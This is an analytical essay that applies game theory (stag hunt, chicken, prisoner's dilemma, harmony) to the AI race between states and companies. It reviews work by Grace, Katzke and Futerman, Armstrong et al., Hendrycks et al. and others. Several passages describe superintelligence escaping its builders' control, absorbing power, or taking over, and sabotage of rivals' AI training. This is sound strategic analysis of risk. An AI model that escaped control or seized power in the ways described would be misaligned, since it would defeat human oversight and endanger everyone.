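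Grace's friends objected that even a sliver of hope might justify racing. If the rival is going to build anyway, and its values are a bit worse than yours, then the whole future depends on who gets there first. To answer them she built a more complicated model in a spreadsheet, where each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and part of one player's safety work helps the other. She chose an example that sounds like a clear case for racing:

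- AI that nobody has made safe has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom.
- The rival is putting everything into speed.
- The rival is somewhat more likely to waste the future if it wins.
- Full investment in safety cuts a player's own chance of being first from 50 percent to zero.

The best choice was still to put everything into safety. Half of that work reached the rival, who was then likely to win with a half-safe system, and that outcome was worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one.

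If that example is right, even fear is no reason to race, and the game is no longer a stag hunt. But the result depends heavily on the rival using half of the safety work, and a rival in a hurry might ignore it. Grace says that the models "probably aren't very good" and concludes only that it is unclear whether to go faster or slower. She argues again in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good, even from a selfish point of view.

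She concludes from these games that a mutual pause is often an equilibrium. Pausing makes little sense if you know that your rival is racing by mistake, but it can make sense if you also talk to them. Her example reverses the usual complaint about China. If the only reason the United States doesn't pass laws to slow AI is that China would "barge ahead", then China is well placed to propose that both slow down, because the Americans would agree.

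### Why winning might not be worth it

In Grace's games, the chance of doom is an assumed number. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should expect that number to be high. Besides the decisive military advantage, they grant supporters of a race that states are rational, know what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival. They then describe three dangers that a state would have to get past to win.

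The first is war. Like Aschenbrenner, they expect the laggard to be tempted to attack the leader's data centres, and they think it might hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman can find only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of this:

- The rival hasn't noticed what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and there is no need to race against it.
- The state keeps its progress secret. They think this unlikely, given the buildings, electricity and people involved.
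- The rival expects to win and so has no reason to attack. That requires a very close race, which leaves nobody any time for safety.

Spying makes the leader's position worse. If the rival can steal the research, the lead disappears. If security is good enough to prevent theft, the rival has more reason to attack.

This supports a stag hunt more strongly than Katzke and Futerman suggest. An attack is most likely when one side is racing and the other has fallen hopelessly behind, so the danger of war lowers T more than it lowers P. In the running model with a 5 percent risk of losing control, racing alone is worth 0.50 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone also risks a war as bad as losing control, a chance of war just over 5 percent would wipe out the whole gain.

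The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general. They argue that it must be worse if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, because a system that could defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat the country that built it. They argue that it must also be more likely, because one country can pull decisively ahead of all others only if its AI improves extremely fast, perhaps by improving itself. A method of control that worked on last month's system might then fail on this month's, with no time to develop another. In the running model, W and p1 are separate numbers, so a person can choose a large W and a small p1. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a larger W comes with a larger p1.

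The third danger is that the winner's own political system doesn't survive. The United States might race China to protect democracy, but if it won, it might lose its own. Whoever controlled the AI, whether a company, the head of the project or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over everybody else in the country as the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. A race would increase this danger because the project would have to go quickly and in secret, so the public would have no say.

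That is a good reason for American voters to dislike a race, but it may not restrain the people who make the decision much. A leader who expects to be in control might count the extra power as part of the prize. An authoritarian government has no liberal democracy to lose, although its rulers would have to worry about which of them ended up with the AI.

To describe the resulting game, Katzke and Futerman print this matrix of payoffs:

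| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The table shows a stag hunt only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player who chooses the column. Then R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, which fits the statement beside the table that "if one player defects, it is better for the other to defect as well". By the usual convention, the first number belongs to the player who chooses the row. A state whose rival defected would then get 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Cooperating would be best whatever the rival did, and the game would be harmony. The slip doesn't damage the argument, but anybody who copies the table should swap the two numbers in each cell where only one player defects.

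### A state that builds anyway

The same paper gives an awkward example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States, which the Americans consider equally bad. Building therefore halves the risk of catastrophe for the United States, so a government that cares only about its own survival builds, even though it is putting all of humanity at risk.

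Katzke and Futerman answer that this does not rule out cooperation. They argue that if both governments see a real chance that building superintelligence leads to war, loss of control or political upheaval, both would rather that nobody built it, and each will hold back if it believes that the other will. They quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the first atomic test burning up the atmosphere. Somebody who thinks like Compton prefers S to P and would hold back even against a rival who was racing, but their argument doesn't require governments to put humanity first in this way.

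In the example, then, the United States builds because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will. If inspections or talks could bring that chance below 10 percent, the same government with the same values would stop. This is a good answer, and it makes the example a stag hunt in which one player doesn't trust the other enough. It also shows how much trust a stag hunt can require. The United States would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would hold back before it did the same, whereas with the payoffs in the matrix, 12 percent would be enough. When Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect, they are relying on payoffs much closer to those in the matrix than to those in their own example.

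A more serious weakness is Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states want only to survive. Winning the race is then worth nothing to states beyond the safety it brings, so in the running model W is zero and T is p1 multiplied by D, which is negative however small the danger is. No such state would race alone. Katzke and Futerman can fairly use this assumption against people who say that America must race purely in self-defence. It has less force against Aschenbrenner, whose argument relied on greed as well as fear. They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants more from victory than survival. He hoped that AI would give democracies "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

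### How dangerous it has to be

Papenhausen's post allows winning to have a value of its own and works out how much danger it takes to cancel that value. In the terms of the running model, racing alone beats a mutual pause only if (1 − p)W is greater than p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss in a disaster. Rearranging gives the crossover, the risk at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt:

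p = W / (W + |D|)

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 50 percent. If disaster is nine times as bad, it is 10 percent, as in the running model, and if disaster is 99 times as bad, it is 1 percent. Papenhausen considers nine times fairly conservative and 99 times plausible, since disaster means that humans completely lose control of the future and probably die out. Grace's game also fits the formula. Its prize and disaster are both ten units, which would put the crossover at 50 percent, but the cost of building lowers it to 45 percent.

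The value of losing, L, does not appear in the formula because the formula compares T, the payoff from racing alone, with R, the payoff from a mutual pause, and a player can't lose to a rival in either case. For the same reason, it doesn't matter who would be the favourite if both raced. L matters only in the comparison between P and S, where a worse defeat gives a player more reason to join a race that has already started. Making a rival's victory worse therefore can't by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

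Papenhausen was answering Hunter Ash, a commentator who rejects AI safety concerns but accepted them for the sake of argument. Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if another country does, whereas building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that has kept a treaty has nothing to retaliate with when it discovers that the other side has cheated. Ash concluded that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

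Papenhausen replies that nuclear deterrence is itself a stag hunt if neither side can destroy all of the other's weapons but whoever strikes first can destroy some of them. In the post's sample payoffs, each side gets 0 if both hold fire and −4 if both strike. If one side strikes first, it gets −2, because the victim retaliates, and the victim gets −5. Each side therefore prefers to hold fire if the other holds fire and to strike if the other strikes. The 50 percent figure is right only for somebody who thinks disaster is no worse than victory is good.

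Ash is still right that a country that trusts the wrong rival over superintelligence could lose everything, whereas one that holds its fire too long in the nuclear example loses only a little more than if it had also struck. Because trust is riskier with superintelligence, a country would want better evidence that its rival was keeping its word, but the added risk doesn't create a temptation to cheat a rival that is keeping it.

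The disappearance of L seems to contradict the RAND model, where a worse defeat widened the range of risks that produce a prisoner's dilemma. But the two models make different assumptions about what happens if nobody races. In RAND's model, one of the cautious countries still builds AGI and the other loses, so racing alone has the added benefit of reducing a country's chance of losing. In Papenhausen's, nothing happens if both sides pause.

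Most real proposals are for a temporary pause, which falls somewhere between the two. Suppose researchers remove the danger during the pause, which then ends in an even race. The pause is now worth the average of W and L instead of zero. If winning is worth 1 and losing −1, the average is still zero and the crossover stays at 10 percent. But if losing is worth −5, the average is −2 and the crossover rises to 30 percent, so a player would rather race alone today at any risk below that. People who fear a rival's victory can therefore leave that fear out of the calculation only if they expect the pause to last or to end in something other than a race.

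Papenhausen thinks that most of the people in charge take the danger seriously enough for the argument to apply to them, and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. The formula also requires a judgment of how bad disaster would be compared with how good victory would be, and the post doesn't report either man's view on that. But if they think disaster would be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good, they can consistently give such an estimate and keep building, as long as they expect their rivals to race.

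### How big the prize looks

When Grace's essay appeared on LessWrong, a reader objected that policymakers expected larger gains from AI than her payoff matrix allowed, and feared each other more. The reader said that most policymakers, and most of the experts in her survey, thought the risks too speculative to outweigh the gains from advancing AI quickly. The experts had said that good results were much more likely than the harms.

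This objection is right that larger gains weaken the case for a stag hunt. If winning in Grace's game is worth 20 instead of 10, and everything else stays the same, T becomes 19 − 30p, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of doom reaches about 63 percent. Mutual fear doesn't move that boundary. It lowers S, which makes a stag hunt harder to resolve but doesn't turn it into a different game.

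The reader described what officials believed, whereas Grace mostly described what they would believe if they understood the danger. Both could be right, but officials act on what they actually believe. Grace thinks those beliefs are easier to change than people assume. She points out that a rival gains nothing from being wrong about the danger, although people who talk about races "sort of expect the enemy to try to believe falsehoods". If misaligned AI would kill everyone, the Chinese government has as much reason to want to know it as the American government does. Her evidence that people listen is informal. She has had no trouble discussing the risk with strangers and drivers, and when she wrote to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, perhaps a hundred replied. This is weak evidence of how a government would weigh the risk against military power.

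A reader of Papenhausen's post suggested that the possible gain is larger for somebody who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, since building it quickly could let them live more or less forever instead of dying. Papenhausen answered that most people who decide such things in government don't take life extension into account, though the heads of AI laboratories might well do so. Those who do may see little difference between a disaster and a long pause, since they expect to die in either case. If the gain from living indefinitely is twice as large for them as the loss from an early death, the formula gives a crossover of 67 percent, and they would race alone at any lower risk. Grace mentions the same motive and observes that reaching this future a bit later would be fine for posterity. But people alive now would miss it, including everybody who will decide whether to pause.

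## The case that it is chicken

A leader who would race alone might still back down if a rival refused to stop, because he thinks a two-way race would be so dangerous that he would rather lose than race. If both leaders think this way, they are playing chicken.

Hardly anybody calls the AI race chicken outright. Clifton lists the game among the classic social dilemmas, and Abraham and colleagues discuss it briefly in an appendix, where they judge its conditions generally unrealistic for AGI. But many people argue that competition makes AI far more dangerous than it would be with a single developer. If competition adds enough danger, the race could be chicken.

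### How much danger a second racer must add

In the running model, suppose that losing is as bad as winning is good, so L = −W. As in Papenhausen's formula, racing alone beats a mutual pause if:

(1 − p1)W > p1|D|

A player whose rival is already racing can join in or give way. Giving way swaps an even chance of victory for certain defeat, unless the rival's AI escapes, and this costs (1 − p1)W. In return, the player avoids the extra risk that a second racer brings, which is worth (p2 − p1)|D|. Giving way is therefore better if:

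(p2 − p1)|D| > (1 − p1)W

In chicken both conditions hold, so (1 − p1)W is greater than p1|D| but less than (p2 − p1)|D|. This is possible only if p2 is more than twice p1.

For the game to be chicken, a second racer must at least double the risk of disaster, and usually must more than double it. Suppose winning is worth 1, disaster is worth −9, and the risk with one racer, p1, is 5 percent. The second racer must then add more than 0.95/9, or about 10.6 percentage points, so the prisoner's dilemma turns into chicken once the risk with two racers, p2, passes about 15.6 percent. If p1 is only 1 percent, p2 must exceed 12 percent, which is twelve times p1. Doubling the risk is enough only as p1 approaches 10 percent, where racing alone stops being worthwhile.

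The value of losing matters a great deal too. The table keeps p1 at 5 percent, winning at 1 and disaster at −9.

| Value of losing (L) | The game is chicken if p2 is above |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 11.1% |
| −1 | 15.6% |
| −5 | 45.7% |
| −9 | Never |

At a p2 of 12 percent, the game is already chicken for a player who values losing at −0.2, because giving way yields −0.64 and joining in yields −0.73. It is still a prisoner's dilemma for a player who values losing at −1, because giving way yields −1.40 and joining in yields −1.08. Chicken is therefore most plausible between rivals who could tolerate each other's victory, such as two companies in the same country.

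The last row of the table describes people who think defeat is as bad as extinction. They have no reason to swerve, because a crash is no worse for them than losing. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributes a similar view to states in general, saying they will race even if catastrophe is likely because they consider guaranteed defeat worse. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

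If several powers take that gamble, they write, the result is "global Russian roulette". The comparison shows why two independent gambles don't usually make a game of chicken. A six-chamber revolver with one bullet has a 16.7 percent chance of firing when someone pulls the trigger. If a second person does the same with another revolver, the chance that at least one fires is 30.6 percent. The second gamble adds slightly less risk than the first, so independent accidents can't produce chicken when losing is as bad as winning is good. They can if losing is milder. If losing is scored at −0.2 and each racer's own risk is between about 6.4 and 10 percent, the game is chicken even if neither racer makes the other more careless.

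### Models that leave chicken out

In RAND's model, as in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one side races or both do, which rules out chicken. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limitations. They write that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more likely to cause a catastrophe than one, but they don't say which game would result.

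We can answer that with a small change to their formulas. Let c1 be the loss to each country if one accelerates and c2 the loss to each if both do. In the example with A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, the extra speed was worth 16. A country will accelerate alone if c1 is below 16, and will give way to an accelerating rival if c2 is more than 16 above c1. If c1 is 10 and c2 is 30, the game is chicken, with payoffs of 66 for accelerating alone, 60 if neither accelerates, 34 for giving way and 30 if both accelerate.

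In their appendix, Abraham and colleagues look for chicken without changing the cost. They find it only under conditions they rightly call unrealistic, such as a cautious country being more likely to win and acceleration benefiting the world. But chicken requires such conditions only because a second racer adds no danger in their model.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a theory of the race on a similar assumption. In that theory, the same catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, and everybody races as if the risk weren't there. This could happen, but only if the danger is the same whichever choice the player makes. In chicken, a driver can prevent the crash by swerving, so the risk of a crash affects the decision.

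### What competition does to caution

The best-known reason to expect a second racer to add danger comes from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, set by luck, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winning team's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the project has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

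A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 in a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how widely capability can vary. When µ is high, capability usually decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

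Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

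s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
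|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. But more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, for example, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak enough to need to take risks. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also adds danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks that it wouldn't take if it thought it might be strong.

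When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions just far enough that overtaking it isn't worth the added risk. The runner-up lets it win, much as a driver swerves in chicken, but the leader's cuts can still make disaster likely. At an enmity of 1, a leader 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

A team with no competitors has no reason to skimp on safety, so in this model p1 is zero. A second racer adds risk only by frightening the first into hurrying, since the second racer's own AI never causes the disaster. p2 can therefore be far above p1 even if the first AI prevents all later ones, as the August 2026 post assumes.

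### Would anyone want to leave that race?

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race that no team can leave. Abraham and colleagues similarly criticize it for leaving out the incentives behind players' decisions to invest. The paper's formulas can still show what a team would gain by leaving a two-team race in which neither team knows its own capability or the other's.

At an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and expects a payoff of 0.25, from an even chance of winning and an even chance that a win is safe. If one team leaves, the other takes full precautions and succeeds, but the team that left counts this as no better than a disaster and gets 0, so it would rather stay. As in the last row of the first table, the players who hate each other most have the most dangerous race and the least reason to give way.

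Now let both numbers be 0.5, so that the teams are less hostile but gain more by skimping on safety. The safety level is still 0.5. Each team expects a payoff of 0.375 from racing but would get 0.5 by leaving the race, because its rival could then finish safely. If a team also does better by racing alone than if nobody builds AI, the game is chicken.

However, the rival has to see that the other team has left the race. A team that secretly drops out gets only 0.25, because its rival keeps cutting corners to beat it. A team that swerves therefore gains mainly by getting its rival to cut fewer corners, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma can't influence the other's choice.

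One withdrawal also achieves little in a crowded race. At an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, the risk falls from 50 percent to zero if one of two teams withdraws, but only from 80 to 75 percent if one of five does. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In some of the paper's cases, merging firms can improve the outcome. Chicken therefore describes two governments that control their own companies better than it describes half a dozen companies, each of which would know that the others would continue without it.

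These percentages are not forecasts, because they rest on the assumptions that precautions always slow development and that a lone developer takes every precaution available. The second assumption is too optimistic. If China stopped, several American companies would still be racing one another and skipping precautions, so p1 would be well above zero, and China's return might add much less than it does in the model. A government would be much more like the model's lone developer if it first made its own companies slow down or merge.

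### Dangers that need two racers

Some dangers could come from the contest itself. Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) calls this the "steering wheel problem", because passengers who fight over the wheel can crash a car long before it reaches any destination. A lone driver can't crash that way, so any risk from the struggle counts toward p2 but not p1.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several ways in which this could happen:

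- A race leaves less time to work out how to control AI and draws money and people away from that work.
- Rivals keep their methods secret, which makes public debate harder and keeps them from sharing safety research.
- Nobody can count AI capabilities as one counts missiles, so two close rivals could both expect to win a war.

Two of these authors had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the need for speed undermines careful development.

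These mechanisms are plausible, but none comes with an estimate of its size, and a modest increase in danger would leave the race a prisoner's dilemma. War could also make chicken less likely, because a laggard's temptation to attack a runaway leader raises p1. The danger of war would make chicken more likely only if a close race carried a much higher risk of war than a one-sided one.

### How to make a rival swerve

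If the race is chicken, a player can win by convincing its rival that it won't stop. In the row of the running model where p1 is 5 percent and p2 is 25 percent, a rival that believes this gets −1.40 by giving way and −2.25 by racing, so it gives way. The committed player then gets 0.50, more than the zero it would get from a mutual pause.

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain power by binding himself, because an opponent who knows the negotiator can't retreat has to retreat instead. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn illustrated the idea with a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window while the oncoming driver is watching. The oncoming driver can then avoid a crash only by swerving. The tactic fails if he has just thrown out his own wheel or didn't see the first wheel thrown out.

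A government could do something similar by starting an enormous public programme that would be humiliating to cancel. Rendall and colleagues recall that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. How China should respond to such a programme depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the announcement changes nothing, because China would race anyway. In a stag hunt, it does harm, because it persuades China to race when it might otherwise have paused. It induces China to hold back only in chicken. Rendall and colleagues expect the stag hunt response. They don't think China is clearly racing towards superintelligence now, but they fear that American talk of a race could make it start.

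Looking reckless can work as well as being committed. A driver who seems drunk or unaware of the other car is frightening because threats and arguments won't sway him. A laboratory head who dismisses the danger of AI may frighten a more worried competitor for the same reason. In chicken, a rival may therefore gain a good deal if others *think* it is wrong about the danger, which would give it a reason to hide its fears. This reverses Grace's point that a rival gains nothing from being wrong about the danger.

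Snyder's 1971 comparison of the two games concludes that players try to show resolve in chicken but need to build trust in a prisoner's dilemma. Acting on this advice is dangerous for anyone who isn't sure which game they are in, because tactics that would win a game of chicken make a mutual race more likely in a stag hunt. Even in chicken, those tactics lead to a crash if both sides use them.

### Giving way from behind

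Giving way is easiest for a player who is already losing. If the laggard has no chance of catching up, joining the race can't bring it victory and only adds to the danger. The benefit of giving way is then:

S − P = (p2 − p1)(L − D)

The laggard gains by stopping whenever a second racer adds any danger and the laggard would rather lose to its rival than to an uncontrolled AI. If losing to the rival is worth −1 and disaster −9, each percentage point of danger it avoids is worth 0.08. This holds even if the laggard thinks disaster is unlikely and doesn't trust the leader to stop.

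The argument still holds if the laggard has a small chance of winning. If p1 is 5 percent and p2 is 10 percent, two evenly matched players are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. But a laggard facing the same risks does better to give way if its chance of winning is below about 22 percent.

The leader could carry on and win, as in ordinary chicken. But if its lead is secure, it might do better to slow down too and use the time to make its system safer. Cutting its risk from 5 to 2 percent would raise its payoff from 0.50 to 0.80, and the laggard's from −1.40 to −1.16. Both sides would then pause, at least for a while, because the laggard surrendered and not because of a treaty.

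The leader would need to be able to tell whether the laggard had resumed work, and be sure of still winning if both started again. A new method that let the laggard jump ahead would ruin the arrangement. Parrack estimates that the American lead in research is only a few months. If so, China is unlikely to consider itself beaten, although America's much larger supply of computing power might eventually persuade it. The laggard would have another reason to continue if finishing second still gave it a useful AI. If there were several laggards, all of them would have to stop.

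The laggard must also be able to bear the result, since the leader may gain permanent power over it. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China makes more sense in chicken than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a believable offer raises L, making it more attractive to give way. But he would have America wait to make the offer until it was clearly winning, and by then both sides would have taken most of the risk.

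### Sabotage as a threat

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals could covertly sabotage the training of its AI models or, in the extreme, attack its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the rivals would have good reason to act, because the state would endanger everybody if it lost control of its AI and could dominate its rivals if it kept control.

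In the running model, the threat of sabotage lowers T, the payoff from racing alone, and can deter racing even if sabotage isn't certain. If sabotage would leave the racer as badly off as losing, at −1, a one-in-three chance of it cuts T from 0.50 to zero. At any higher chance, the racer prefers a mutual pause, and the game is no longer chicken or a prisoner's dilemma.

But a threat to strike can itself create a game of chicken. The racer decides whether to continue and the rival decides whether to strike, and if neither backs down, they may end up at war. A rival that fears war more than defeat will let the racer win, and the racer may guess this and continue. The threat is therefore credible only if the rival prefers the risks of a strike to losing. As a precedent for that preference, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the United States, which seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme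 in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, so the case is equally good evidence that states back down.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. They think either could become willing to if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The threat would then grow stronger as the racer came closer to winning, but the racer would also have more to lose by stopping.

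To make a collision less likely, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, let others see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The last measure would also make an attack easier to order. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Reassurance helps only if the rival would hold back once it felt safe, as a player in a stag hunt would. In chicken, a rival that felt safe from attack would have one less reason to stop.

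## The views that both should stop, or both go on, whatever the rival does

Some people think the right choice is the same whatever a rival does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody should build superintelligence, even if somebody else is about to. If they are right, the game is harmony. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that slowing AI down causes deaths. That would be just as true if every country slowed down together, so the game may be a deadlock if he is right.

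### A race that nobody can win

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whoever builds superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, part of the book's online supplement, answers no. It argues that present methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend, and that learning how to do so would normally take a lot of trial and error, which superintelligence doesn't allow. The operators at Chernobyl had a well-understood reactor and safety manuals, though they neglected the manuals. AI engineers have nothing comparable, and an AI doesn't simply take on the preferences of the people who build it, so the supplement concludes that it makes no difference how careful or well-meaning they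 are.

In the running model, this view puts both risks of disaster close to 100 percent. If both are 99 percent, and winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9, racing alone is worth −8.90, so nobody would start a race. If the rival has already started, joining in is worth −8.91 and staying out −8.92. The 0.01 gained by joining technically makes the game a stag hunt, but racing costs money, and any cost above 0.01 makes it a harmony game.

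The argument holds only under this extreme pessimism. If the risk is 50 percent, joining a race that a rival has already started still raises a player's payoff by 0.50.

Yudkowsky and Soares want collective action to stop AI. This makes sense even if the game is harmony, because a player can still die if a rival makes a mistake. They think the main obstacle is that world leaders don't realize the danger, so a ban would restrain leaders who believe they are playing some other game.

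In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for harmony without assuming that disaster is almost certain. He says companies and countries race because each believes that intelligence is power and that it would be the best steward of that power. He replies that AGI will absorb power instead of granting it, so AI itself will win the race. By AGI he means a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. He thinks its owners could neither understand nor predict it, so they couldn't control it, even if it happened to treat them well. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that superintelligence might put one state at the top of a world hierarchy, but could take that place itself if it escaped.

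If the winner gives up its power just as the loser does, W is no higher than L. A leader then gains nothing by joining a rival's race, whatever the level of risk, and even a small drawback is a reason to stay out. But this would deter leaders only if they believed that nobody can own such a system in any useful sense. An ambitious leader with confident engineers may well disagree with Aguirre about that and expect a large gain from winning.

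### The wooden horse

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace separates what people are doing from what would serve their interests. Companies are plainly racing, but that may not be good for them. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but chess is the wrong strategy for anyone who wants a prize. The difference matters to Grace because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great burdens on others. They also use it to justify not negotiating, since they assume that their rivals won't stop when they have so much to gain from racing.

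She compares the AI race to a group of cities, each struggling to pull a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do. A horse might contain treasure or enemy agents, and nobody knows which. The fact that other cities are pulling in horses is a poor reason to want the biggest one in your own town square.

The Trojan horse image separates conduct from incentives well, but it makes harmony look more likely than it is. Soldiers hidden in a horse sack only the city that pulled it in, so a neighbour that left its own horse outside is safe. Suppose each horse has a 20 percent chance of holding soldiers, and the rival city has pulled one in. With the usual values, a city that leaves its horse outside has an expected payoff of −0.80. Joining in lowers that to about −1.6, mostly because the city might be sacked, so it does better to stay out. But an AI that escapes from a rival's laboratory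 endangers everybody, so a closer image would put all the rivals inside one city wall. In the running model, staying out at the same risk is worth −2.60 and joining in −1.80, which makes the game a stag hunt.

Grace used an image without this problem in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for Time. A crowd stands on thin ice, and everybody could reach riches on the far shore by walking carefully. One person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint too, and less carefully. Everyone shares the danger, and a second sprinter strains the ice further. Latecomers still find riches, so there is less reason to sprint if Bob does.

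Grace concludes only that AI "could be" the opposite of a race. Whether it is depends on factors including how much a slower pace improves safety, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how much the danger rises when others speed up.

### If the loser's AI can also escape

As Papenhausen conceded, harmony would cover the whole upper range of risk if a loser's AI could also cause a disaster. Where that range begins depends on how dangerous the second system is. Suppose that each system has a chance p of being one that would escape control, and that the winner's system stays under control but the loser's doesn't. Let k be the chance that the loser's system can still cause a disaster. The second racer then adds kp(1 − p) to the risk. With the usual values, the benefit of staying out of a rival's race is:

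S − P = (1 − p)(9kp − 1)

This is positive once p is greater than 1/(9k). In every row of the table, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at risks below 10 percent.

| Chance that the loser's escaped AI can cause disaster (k) | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Above 10% | Never |
| 25% | 10% to 44% | Above 44% |
| 50% | 10% to 22% | Above 22% |
| 100% | 10% to 11% | Above 11% |

This is a better argument for harmony than the one from near-certain doom, because it holds at levels of risk that many worried people consider realistic. But k may be small, because if self-improvement turns a lead of a few months into overwhelming superiority, the winner's AI should be able to contain the loser's. People who doubt that a short lead would be so decisive have more reason to fear the second system, but also less reason to think that winning matters.

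### What a pause would cost

The case for deadlock starts from what everybody would lose by stopping. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in 2023, Andreessen calls AI development a moral obligation and says it may cause the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time. In a manifesto a few months later, he called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023).

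He calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. This is a poor argument, because a program doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal its makers didn't intend.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an economic argument against pausing AI. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human workers would raise growth rates at least tenfold. It would then drive most improvements in living standards, so the post compares pausing it to pausing electricity in 1880.

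Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, is more careful than Andreessen. He takes the possibility of extinction seriously but thinks AI is very unlikely to cause it and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die who might have lived with faster medical progress.

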